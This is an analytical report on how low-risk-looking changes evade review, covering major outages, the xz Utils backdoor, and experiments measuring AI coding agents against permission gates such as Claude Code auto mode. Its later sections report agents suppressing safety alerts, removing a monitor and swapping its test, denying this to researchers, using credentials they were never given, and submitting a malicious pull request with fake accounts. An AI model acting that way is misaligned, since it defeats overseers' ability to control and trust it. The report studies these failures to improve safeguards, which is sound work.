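CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. CrowdStrike tested new sensor code automatically and manually, then released it to its own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content, the other kind, specifies which patterns of behaviour the sensor looks for. CrowdStrike checked these updates with an automatic validator, then released them to customers without a staged rollout. The review stresses that this content is configuration data and "not code or a kernel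 driver", but the sensor reads the data while it runs, and bad data can crash it.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a feature to its sensor to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The tests missed the mismatch because they put a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. CrowdStrike released four updates for the feature in March and April that also had a wildcard in that field, and all of them worked.

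On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more, and one of them set a real condition for field 21. The validator passed it because it was also built to expect 21 inputs. Sensors then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled millions of Windows devices, as The Hacker News (2024) reported.

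A file-type rule would have let this update through. CrowdStrike's process already worked much like one, since it checked code and data differently. A size rule would probably have missed the update too, because the harmful part was one condition in one field. A path rule covering these files would have flagged it, along with the four harmless updates before it and every other update of this kind. CrowdStrike sends these updates by a fast route so that it can respond to new attacks.

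CrowdStrike lists the earlier successful updates among its reasons for releasing the July updates, but none of the earlier ones had used the faulty field. Meta's requirement that a runbook have a clean record over sixty days has the same weakness, because past success is evidence only about the kinds of change in the record.

### Google Cloud's policy data, June 2025

Every request that a customer's software sends to Google Cloud passes through a program called Service Control, which checks that the customer has permission and is within its quota. Ventrata, a Google customer, reposted Google's full report on the outage of 12 June 2025 on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

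Google added a new quota check to Service Control on 29 May and released the code region by region, so that a fault would show up in one place before it spread. But the part that later failed would run only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout, so it never ran. It did not handle missing values, and Google had not put it behind a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code for a few users at a time.

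Two weeks later, a policy change went into Service Control's database with some fields unintentionally blank. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's systems copied the new data to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40. Some larger regions took longer to recover because the restarting programs overloaded the database, and one took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully.

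A rule that sorts diffs would have missed the policy change, which was a new database entry with no file path or file type. Google's report doesn't mention anyone reviewing the entry. The code change did go through a repository, and a path rule might well have put such a central program in a high tier. The code was rolled out carefully in any case, and no problem appeared during the rollout.

This incident is an accidental version of the earlier example in which one change adds a function that nothing calls and a later change calls it. The code did no harm until data that arrived later triggered it. Google had released the code in stages, but not the data, and has since promised to release such data gradually.

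### Cloudflare's generated file, November 2025

Cloudflare scores visits to its customers' websites by how likely they are to come from a bot. The machine-learning model that assigns the scores needs a file listing the traits, or features, it should use. A program builds this file from a database every five minutes and sends it across Cloudflare's whole network, because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

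At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on that database (Cloudflare, 2025). The change let users see listings for certain underlying tables that they could already access. The query that built the feature file retrieved the list of every column in a table with a certain name, but didn't specify the database. After the change, it also returned the columns of the underlying copy, and the file more than doubled in length.

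Cloudflare's proxy, the software that carries traffic between visitors and websites, had a limit of 200 features and crashed when the file exceeded it. Normal use was about 60 features, and doubling that gives only 120, so the published figures don't fully explain how the file passed 200. Websites across the network showed error pages from about 11:20 until 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

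Engineers were rolling out the permission change gradually, but this gave little protection because the file the query produced went to the whole network. The file was bad whenever the query ran on an updated part of the database and good otherwise. The network therefore kept failing and recovering, which at first led the engineers to suspect an attack.

A path rule might have sent the permission change to a security reviewer, since access control obviously needs protection. But that reviewer would mainly have checked whether users were gaining access they shouldn't have, and they weren't. The change caused harm through a query that it didn't modify.

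A size rule would have caught the generated file if Cloudflare had applied it before sending the file out. The file's size was normally fixed, so its sudden doubling was a clear warning. The proxy did have a size limit, but it applied only after the file had been sent out, and the proxy crashed when it could have rejected the file and kept using the previous one. Cloudflare has said it will check files that its own systems generate as strictly as it checks input from users.

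### The xz Utils backdoor, March 2024

The three accidents appear to have been unintended bypasses, but the attack on xz Utils was deliberate. xz Utils is compression software included in many Linux systems. In 2021, Lasse Collin maintained it alone as an unpaid hobby project.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the attack from public records. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021 and then did useful work. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and from March 2023 was publishing releases.

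In February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor, hidden code that would let the attacker run commands on other people's computers. Part of it was in files that looked like test data. Tests for compression software routinely include damaged or unusual compressed files, which a reviewer can't read as text. Another part was in the release package that people download but not in the public repository. Release packages normally contain some files that the repository doesn't, so one more was not suspicious. The backdoor also relied on an apparent speed improvement that another suspicious account had contributed in 2023.

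In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Andres Freund describes finding the backdoor after noticing that remote logins on a development version of Debian, a widely used Linux system, were using a lot of processor time. A tool that checks how programs use memory was also reporting errors. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without it. Freund published a warning on 29 March 2024, when the affected versions had reached few systems apart from pre-release ones, so the attack probably did only a small part of the harm it could have done.

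The attacker combined splitting, relocation and indirection. They prepared for more than two years and hid code in test and release material. The target was the program that handles remote logins, but none of its files changed, so a path rule protecting them would not have matched anything. On Debian and some other systems, the login program loads a library that in turn loads code from xz.

Rules based on the author would have failed as well. Jia Tan was a maintainer with a long record of good work, and a code-owner rule would have accepted Jia Tan's approval. A file-type rule could have flagged the test files because they weren't human-readable, but the project already had many legitimate files like them. Freund points out a stronger clue, which is that no test in the first backdoored release used the new files. To notice this, someone would have had to check what used the files, because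 their names, types and locations didn't reveal it.

The evidence of intent is much better here than in a typical suspicious diff. When the memory errors appeared, Jia Tan published a false fix to explain them, then changed the hidden files to remove the real cause.

### Agents in 2026

None of these four reports attributes the change to an AI agent. The closest case involving an agent comes from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing a model with its usual safety filters switched off. In one run, the agent submitted a malicious pull request to a real open-source project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, much as the xz attacker seems to have done. The maintainer refused the change, so it did not pass as routine. AISI discovered the attempt after its security monitoring flagged data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that hides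 where traffic comes from.

OpenAI has disclosed cases that look more like ordinary work. In October 2026, an agent on an internal coding job removed its own safety monitor while copying code from another project, then denied it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI has not determined whether agents in such cases were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. It's also unclear what review the change received, so the case isn't evidence that a risk rule let it through.

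### The same change can be harmless elsewhere

In the CrowdStrike, Google, Cloudflare and xz incidents, the effect of a change depended on which software read it. Each incident includes a comparison that shows this.

| Change | Where it did harm or could have | Where it was harmless or did less |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's July update | Windows computers with the February 2024 sensor or a later one | Mac and Linux computers, which don't use the file |
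| Google's new quota code | Every region, once the blank policy data arrived | Every region during the two weeks before |
| Cloudflare's oversized file | Newer version of the proxy, which returned error pages | Older version, which stayed up but gave every visitor a bot score of zero |
| xz Utils 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 | Debian, Fedora and similar systems, where the login program loads xz code | Arch, Gentoo and NixOS, where it doesn't |

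A change to the software that does the reading can also make the difference. In late February 2024, a programmer proposed that the library connecting the login program to xz should stop loading xz automatically. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* suggests that this change would have defeated the backdoor without anyone editing xz or knowing that the backdoor existed. The proposal may also have made the attacker hurry.

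A static risk classifier examines a file without information about which programs read it. It could still have caught some of these changes if someone had listed the right files in advance. For instance, a company could treat anything a running program reads as code, whatever its file type. That rule would cover CrowdStrike's content, Google's policy data and Cloudflare's feature file, but also more harmless data than people could review. Cloudflare's feature file alone has 288 new versions a day. A more selective classifier would need information about which programs depend on each file and what happens to them if the file is wrong.

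A higher risk tier might not have prevented the accidents, though. In all three, new data triggered a fault in existing code. CrowdStrike's sensor didn't check the length of a list, Google's program couldn't handle a blank field, and Cloudflare's proxy crashed when a file was too long. The sensor code had been through CrowdStrike's full testing process, and Google's code had been through its regional rollout. A reviewer of the new data would have had to spot a fault in other code that those earlier checks had missed. Releasing the data more slowly would have been more reliable, because the first machines to crash would have revealed the fault even if no one understood the cause.

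### What incidents leave uncounted

These cases were recorded because they went wrong, so they can't show how often routine changes cause harm. For the feature that failed at CrowdStrike, one of six updates caused the crash, but the company sends many other updates by the same route, and its reports don't include the number. At Cloudflare, a file rebuilt every five minutes has more than 100,000 versions a year. The failure rate for that route would be tiny, although one failure stopped most of the company's core traffic for hours.

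Incident reports are not enough to calculate a false negative rate, because they cover only some of the risky changes that got through. The calculation requires a count of all risky changes, including those that closer checking caught and those that by luck did no harm. The four cases here also can't show that lightly checked changes cause more harm than closely checked ones, because they were chosen to illustrate routine changes. Closely checked changes cause incidents too, as one did in Vercel's trial.

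CrowdStrike's need to test field 21 with a real condition seems obvious only in hindsight. Before July 2024, that field was one of a very large number of details, and a team that wrote a special rule for each would have sent nearly every change to full checking. It is fairer to judge a proposed rule by replaying it on past changes and counting how many harmless ones it would have held, as Mockus and colleagues did with Meta's list of risky folders. None of the post-incident reports includes such a test of its remedies.

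Accidents are also much easier to find than attacks. When millions of computers crash or a large part of the web shows error pages, people notice within minutes. A successful backdoor causes no obvious failure, and a programmer found this one after noticing that logins took an extra half-second. Attacks of this kind may therefore be more common than the published cases suggest, but nobody can say by how much.

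## Experiments on agents working under permission checks

Unlike incident reports, an experiment can measure a false negative rate, because the experimenter decides beforehand which actions are off limits and then counts how many succeed. Several such experiments test auto mode in Claude Code, which is a permission gate, a check that allows or blocks an agent's action before it runs. The gate judges one command or one file edit at a time, while a code reviewer may see the combined diff from many such steps hours later.

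### How auto mode sorts actions

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user to approve each command and file edit. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and over time many stopped paying attention to what they approved, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By June 2026, about half of active users also had a rule that approved commands by name, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules approved anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice permits almost any action.

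Auto mode sets those broad rules aside and sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that only read, such as searching files, run immediately. So does anything covered by a narrow rule of the user's own.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

Sorting actions by tool and file location is itself a static risk classifier. Anthropic let project edits through so that routine coding wouldn't have to wait, and reasoned that people could review the edits later in version control. That works if someone does review them, but at a company where low-risk diffs merge unread, an edit could get past the permission check because a reviewer is expected to see it later, and then merge unread because its path looks harmless.

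The classifier in the third tier is a language model that works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Both stages get the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent couldn't argue its way past the check, and the outputs because a file or web page might contain planted instructions. But without this information, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or guessed.

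The third-tier classifier is supposed to judge an action by what it would do rather than how it looks. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier considers the script's contents, and it treats a chain of commands as one action. This guards against some forms of indirection and splitting, but only for actions that reach the classifier.

### Anthropic's first error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. In an "overeager" action, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what its user had authorised.

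| Actions tested | Number | Error measured | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions from real sessions | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cut false positives to about a twentieth of their previous level but more than doubled the share of overeager actions that got through. This trade-off may be worthwhile, because users would soon go back to approving everything if a gate wrongly stopped one action in twelve.

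The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, since it came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

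### The April stress test

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact limits often weren't. The requests covered four kinds of maintenance: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computing cluster, restarting unhealthy services and deleting outdated stored files (artifacts). Some requests named a single item, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

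For each request, a fixed policy determined which items the user had authorised, based on the ticket, the owner and whether the system was for testing or live use. Similar items, such as a colleague's job with nearly the same name, were off limits. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in isolated containers with simulated tools, and attempted 253 actions that would change something. A stronger model, Claude Opus, compared each action with the policy. A person independently checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

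| Task | Unauthorised actions | Allowed by auto mode | Authorised actions | Blocked by auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 17 (53.1%) | 57 | 6 |
| Deleting artifacts | 84 | 78 (92.9%) | 4 | 1 |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 17 (77.3%) | 10 | 2 |
| Restarting services | 4 | 3 (75.0%) | 40 | 13 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) were project edits that never reached the classifier, and 51 of those were unauthorised. Of the 160 that did, the classifier missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 authorised ones (31.9%).

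More than half of the misses were therefore actions that the classifier had evaluated and allowed. Sending it every project edit would close the gap in the tier rule, but if it were no more accurate on edits than on commands, the overall miss rate would fall only from 81% to about 70%. The gate was stricter on requests about live systems, but mostly because it blocked more actions of every kind. Its false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while its false negative rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%.

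The gate also made little difference to how many tasks the agent completed safely. It completed 42 (32.8%) with auto mode on and 38 (29.7%) when Ji and colleagues turned the permission checks off.

### How agents came to edit the state files

The artifact task shows how a file edit can replace a command that the gate would have checked. The user asked the agent to delete some outdated files from cloud storage. The agent couldn't find the usual command-line tool, so it edited a project file that listed the stored objects and deleted entries from it, sometimes including entries it had no authority to remove. Auto mode allowed this as a routine project edit.

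These edits account for 49 of the 78 misses in the artifact task. The other 29 reached the classifier, which allowed them and blocked only six others. Without the edits, the miss rate for this task would still have been 83%.

This is relocation, but Ji and colleagues stress that it was not deliberate evasion and that the agent used the most natural tool it had. The order of events supports them, since the agent turned to the file when a tool was missing, not because the gate had refused anything. Comparing these runs with the ones that had no gate would test this further, because if agents edited the list just as often without a gate, the gate can't have been the reason.

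The test probably makes project edits look more harmful than they usually are. In real cloud storage, removing an entry from a local list wouldn't normally delete the stored file. Some projects contain files that control live systems, such as one that specifies which servers should exist. But changes to such a file often take effect only when someone runs a command to apply them, so a gate could still block them at that point.

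Ji and colleagues also note that they tested one model on four artificial tasks, with one run per request, and deliberately placed forbidden items next to permitted ones. Their 81.0% is therefore not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from ordinary work. The experiment shows that the gate can fail badly when a request leaves its limits unclear, but it did not measure how often real requests are like that.

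### Auto mode against human approval

Anthropic's August results look very different, partly because the dangerous actions were easier to recognise. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands (143 of 1,053). Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands (937), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed.

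The swapped requests contained commands, so the test did not cover the project edits that skip the classifier. A clearly dangerous command is also easier to refuse than the cancellation of a job that might belong to a colleague. The April and August results are consistent with each other if auto mode is good at spotting danger but poor at determining exactly what a user has authorised.

The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own systems, who would bear the consequences of a mistake. But real users also approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic. The testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If this decline also occurs in ordinary use, replacing human approval with an imperfect gate may lose little safety, at least when the human approves dozens of actions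 in a row.

Real sessions show the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker. Among sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing different work.

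Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for weaknesses in the classifier. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including some that Anthropic had seen while making the changes. Among the attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught, so the improvement wasn't limited to attacks Anthropic had seen.

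In an incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this. As in the artifact task, the agent looked for another route after the obvious one failed, but here the classifier checked the new route.

### How auto mode treats project edits now

Project edits still skip the classifier, except for edits to protected paths. As of September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists these paths, which include the folder where git stores a project's history, Claude Code's own settings, and the start-up files that a command shell runs automatically. Other programs act on many of these files, so checking edits to them guards against indirection in places that Anthropic anticipated. The protected paths couldn't cover every project's own data files, and they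 don't include an ordinary list of stored objects like the one in the April test.

The classifier can cover some of the gap when the agent tries to commit or push the code, because its record of the session includes earlier edits. By default it blocks a change that would send secrets elsewhere when the code runs, or that would make a release expose more than before. Checking at this later stage suits source code, which usually does nothing until somebody runs or releases it, but doesn't help with a file that takes effect as soon as the agent saves it.

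Auto mode's current rules also block an agent from approving its own pull requests, merging pull requests that no human has approved or turning off automated tests. An organisation that lets an AI reviewer approve low-risk changes would presumably need an exception.

Anthropic has also changed what happens after a refusal. In March, three refusals in a row or twenty in total handed control to a person, or ended the run if nobody was present. Now an unattended run continues without the blocked action. In most sessions the agent now gets only a fixed message that the classifier blocked the action, with no explanation. This gives the agent less information it could use to evade the classifier, but also less help in finding a safe alternative.

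An agent may eventually get a dangerous action past the classifier, as it may with a fixed rule, so the risk depends heavily on whether it keeps trying.

### Written rules and refusals

Many teams put a page of instructions for agents in the repository instead of relying on a gate. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, November 2026), an independent study, compared the two approaches by giving agents small programming jobs with built-in temptations. In one job, a service rejected the agent's request, while the documentation mentioned an older route marked "do not use". Another offered a destructive administrator's shortcut, a third included a planted instruction to send an access token to an unfamiliar address, and a fourth recommended an invented software package.

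Three agents faced these situations: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Dhuri turned off the agents' own permission checks. In every task except the package task, a simple gate blocked a fixed list of requests without using a language model. Some runs had a rules file that forbade the tempting action, and others had no file. Another group had a neutral file of similar length and no gate.

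With the gate in place, agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs. All five runs used OpenCode with DeepSeek, three without a rules file and two with one, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. In the 45 comparable runs with the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in seven runs, and the service rejected three of them.

The study can't show whether the rules file reduced forbidden requests. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the runs with the rules file and with no file took place only behind the gate, and the difference between three attempts and two is too small to interpret. One side result suggests that written rules can matter. OpenCode used an access token it found in the repository in all five runs with no file and in four of five with the neutral file. With the rules file, which forbade using such credentials, it tried this in only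 one of five runs, and the gate stopped it.

Written rules can also have unintended effects. On ordinary programming tasks, the rules file cut Codex CLI's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%. One line in the file required certain requests to include a unique key so that repeating them would do no harm. Codex applied this rule to parts of the program where the task hadn't asked for it, and those parts failed the tests. The other three agents in that part of the study lost less than 2.5 points with the same file. The effect of a written rule depends on how each agent interprets it, whereas a gate applies the same list to every agent.

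Most agents accepted a refusal. In 44 of the 45 runs in which the service turned down their request, they stopped and reported it. Of the five runs in which the gate blocked a forbidden request, four ended after a single attempt. In the fifth, OpenCode sent seven requests to the destructive route and tried more than one credential, including an administrator's token from a backup file. Nobody had given it this access for the task, but its final message openly described the attempts and the refusals.

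### OpenAI's monitoring cases

Two cases at OpenAI are more worrying because the agents interfered with a safety system and gave misleading accounts of their actions. According to The Korea Times, the cases happened on 3 and 6 October 2026. Zorz (2026) describes the steps in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

In the 3 October case, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build tests from employees' comments on Slack, a workplace chat service, and told it not to post anything there. When the monitor for misbehaviour stalled, the agent decided that the instruction didn't apply to automatic safety alerts. A second agent working for it agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then reversed that decision and ordered the alerts suppressed, and the second agent emptied the lists of people who would receive them. The main agent told the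 researcher only that it had sent no messages.

This is a real example of indirection. A change to the monitor's settings meant that no person would be notified of the problems it found. The monitor still recorded them, so a check on whether it was running would have found nothing wrong.

In the 6 October case mentioned earlier, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor while copying code and then denied it. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it passed the job to a helper, it weakened that requirement to monitoring "as appropriate" to the code they were copying. The agent and its helper then took this as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced the test that required monitoring with one that required its absence, so the tests would have given no warning to a reviewer or rule that relied on them.

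OpenAI requires a permission gate called Auto-Review for all internal use of its coding agent, and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. If the gate was running in these two cases, it failed to stop either. OpenAI has since given the gate specific instructions about monitoring. OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent that was still monitored itself launched other software with monitoring off.

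Both agents explicitly considered the monitor before interfering with it, so these weren't accidents in the way the artifact edits were. But that doesn't establish why they acted. The Slack agent may have applied an instruction too broadly, and the copying agent may have given too much weight to matching the original code. The denial is harder to explain as a mistake, although an agent can also be wrong about work its helper did. To find out more, OpenAI plans to rerun the agents from the same point and compare their behaviour in paired tests.

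These cases don't give a rate either. In a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That suggests improvement, but the count excludes any misbehaviour the monitoring didn't detect.

### Grading the evidence

The experiments support some claims about agents and permission checks much better than others.

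| Behaviour | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|
| Unintended bypass | Strong that it happens; its frequency in ordinary work is unknown |
| Persistence after a refusal | Limited: a few recorded cases, with most agents stopping in the one small study |
| Instructed evasion | Moderate that models are able to do it |
| Unprompted strategic splitting | No direct evidence |

Unintended bypass has the best support because Ji and colleagues counted the actions and confirmed in the logs that these had skipped the classifier. The problem extends beyond file edits. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) tested eight coding agents and found that all their checkers approved some commands that broke the policy when the shell ran them. An agent can also bypass a check needlessly. In an article on long-running models, OpenAI describes a model that started a second copy of its coding agent with permission checks off to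 use a tool it could have reached with the checks on.

The evidence that agents persist after being blocked consists of one run in Dhuri's study, with seven blocked requests, and some retries in the April stress test. When auto mode blocked a command to restart several services, the agent tried restarting them one at a time. The user had authorised many of those restarts, so retrying them was a reasonable response to a mistaken refusal. A test of harmful persistence would need to record what agents do after correct refusals, across far more runs than the five in Dhuri's study.

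Experiments that instruct a model to evade checks can show whether it is able to, but not that it would do so unasked. The news site Forkast reports that monitors reading only GPT-6 Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of cases when the model was instructed to evade them. Auto mode's classifier, by contrast, never reads the agent's reasoning. Other researchers instruct agents to spread harmful work over many changes.

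None of the experiments described here tested whether agents strategically split their work without being told to. Such a test would need a size limit, a reason for the agent to avoid it, and a count of the pieces. The restart commands come closest, since the agent divided a blocked action into smaller ones, but an agent would also do that to find out which service was causing the refusal.

The stress test offers some evidence that splitting would work. Auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single item and 77.6% when the request used a broad description that could match many items. Ji and colleagues caution that part of this difference comes from the mix of tasks. If small actions do pass more easily, training that rewards agents for finishing tasks could favour splitting even if the agent never plans it, as the theory of gaming predicts.

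A direct experiment could give agents the same large programming tasks in three versions of a repository. One would have no size limit, another would state a limit in a file the agent can read, and the third would enforce the same limit without stating it. If agents split their changes into more pieces from the start when they could read the limit, they would be responding to the written rule. If they did so only after refusals, they would be learning the limit by trial. Researchers could then check the agents' recorded reasoning for signs that they split changes to avoid review rather than to follow the repository's rules.

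## Classifying a change by what it does

In the artifact test, edits to a file list skipped auto mode's classifier because of the file's location, regardless of what the edits did. Four other methods try to classify a change by its effect. Rice's theorem rules out doing this exactly, so each method approximates it. One estimates which code the change can reach, one estimates whether the program's outputs differ, one estimates what new access the program gains, and one uses a language model to read the code and judge the effect.

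### Following dependencies from an edit

Change-impact analysis starts from edited code and lists everything else the edit could affect. *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* (2018) gives the example of a function that reads files, where a change can affect any part of the program that uses the function. The analysis builds a dependency graph, which links each piece of code to whatever it relies on. It then follows the links backwards from the edited function to its callers, then to their callers, until none are left. If it reaches anything on a list of sensitive operations, the change goes to a higher tier.

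Suppose an online shop has a helper function, `tidy_text`, that removes extra spaces. A programmer wants shorter product labels and adds two lines that cut the text to 20 characters.

| Step | Functions found | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Edited function | `tidy_text` | `utils/text.py` |
| Its callers | `make_label`, `find_account` | `catalogue/labels.py`, `accounts/lookup.py` |
| Their callers | `product_page`, `check_login` | `catalogue/page.py`, `auth/login.py` |

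The login check finds a customer's account by comparing tidied user names. After the edit, two customers whose user names share the first 20 characters look the same, so the shop may check a password against the wrong account. Cloudflare's tier function would put this change in the trivial tier, because it edits two lines in one file and touches no sensitive path. In the dependency graph, `check_login` is two steps from the edited code.

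The analysis would also reach `check_login` if the programmer had only found a faster way to remove spaces. It finds what a change can affect, not whether the effect is harmful, so harmless edits to widely used code cause false alarms.

Calls are the easiest links to trace. If the shop kept the number 20 in a settings file, the tool would also have to track that `tidy_text` reads that setting. In the outages at CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare, the harmful input reached a running program as data, which an ordinary call graph doesn't include. A company would have to record separately which programs read which files and database entries.

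Call graphs also miss some calls. Researchers measure this by running a program, recording which functions call which, and looking for those links in the graph. In *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022), one analysis missed 15,060 links that occurred when the test programs ran. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) found that methods designed to leave out impossible calls often also overlook a significant share of the real code. A missing link can hide the route from a helper function to a login check.

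The 2018 study of impact prediction compared four kinds of call graph for Java. The more sophisticated graphs found more of the affected code, but the simplest had the best balance between misses and false alarms. That balance may be wrong for deciding who reviews a change, since failing to flag an affected login check usually does more harm than an unnecessary review.

### Assay's evidence requirements

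*Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) uses a dependency graph to decide how much evidence a change needs before it can merge. The tool gives each module, usually a folder, a fingerprint computed from its contents and the fingerprints of everything it depends on. When the shop's helper changes, the fingerprint of the login module, which depends on it, changes too, and any earlier passing results for the login tests expire.

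Assay also gives each module a risk score:

r = ½ min(1, commits in the past 90 days / 20) + ½ min(1, modules that depend on it / 10)

If the shop's helper module had 4 recent commits and 10 dependants, it would score 0.6. The number of affected modules, their share of the whole repository and the highest risk score among them determine the level of evidence:

| Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|
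| 0 | Passing tests for the changed modules |
| 1 | Passing tests for every affected module |
| 2 | Also a style check, a scan for leaked secrets and an adversarial review |
| 3 | Also approval by a person |

Someone other than the author must accept the evidence at every level, although that reviewer can be another AI agent.

The score measures how much other code depends on a module, not how sensitive the module is. A login module with 2 recent commits and 1 dependant would score only 0.1, so a direct edit to the password check might only need to pass tests. A company that used Assay would still need its list of sensitive folders.

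Tiwari and colleagues tested the merge check with 12 scripted scenarios in a small Python project. It passed the three honest ones and blocked the nine that broke its rules. In one of these nine, the script broke the code and substituted an empty test for the one that would have failed. The remaining tests passed and a careless reviewer accepted the result, but Assay blocked the merge because fewer tests had run. The scenarios show that the design works as intended, but they can't show its error rate in use, because the same people designed the tricks and the checks and no AI agent took part. Tiwari and colleagues call for independent attempts to defeat Assay.

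They also indexed the 1,142 files of FastAPI, a Python web framework, in about half a second, and updated the index after one edit in a tenth of a second. Only 8 of FastAPI's 195 modules would need a person's approval if edited, compared with 24 of 90 in Axum, a similar framework for Rust. These figures count modules rather than edits, so they may understate reviewers' work, because programmers edit central modules more often. FastAPI's main package, where edits need approval, had more commits in 90 days than any other module.

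In another experiment, they edited four random modules at a time and checked which earlier test results were now out of date. A check that looked only at the edited modules missed between 23% and 68% of the outdated results, depending on the repository. This roughly measures what a rule misses when it considers only the edited folder. The true share may be higher, because in most languages Assay finds dependencies by matching text patterns, which misses links that a program creates as it runs.

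### Comparing behaviour before and after

If a change is described as refactoring, a tool can check that description with differential testing, which runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and reports any difference in output. In the earlier example of the "tidied-up" search page, any search with more than 20 matches would reveal the change.

Mistakes of this kind can be much harder to see. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) describes one made by IntelliJ IDEA, a code editor. The original program read the first item of a list only if a condition was true. The editor's automatic refactoring moved that code into a new function and passed it the item as an input. Java works out a function's inputs before running it, so the program now always read the item, and crashed when the list was empty. Even experienced developers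 of the editor didn't understand the bug report at first. The refactoring followed a fixed recipe, like those that Meta exempts from AI review.

A project's existing tests are the easiest source of inputs, but they miss many changes in behavior. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six language models to make small Python programs faster or simpler, and to leave the code alone if they couldn't do so safely. They then compared the old and new versions of each program on 1,000 or 2,000 inputs from a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of test inputs.

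Of the 3,538 refactorings that ran properly, 933 (26%) changed the program's behaviour. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. All six models tested are older, so today's agents probably make fewer such mistakes. The existing tests missed 202 of the 933 behaviour changes (22%). Assuming every correct refactoring passed its tests, about 7% of the refactorings that passed had changed the program's behaviour. Having more tests didn't necessarily help. One set of problems had about seven times as many tests per problem as another, but its tests missed a slightly larger share of the behaviour changes.

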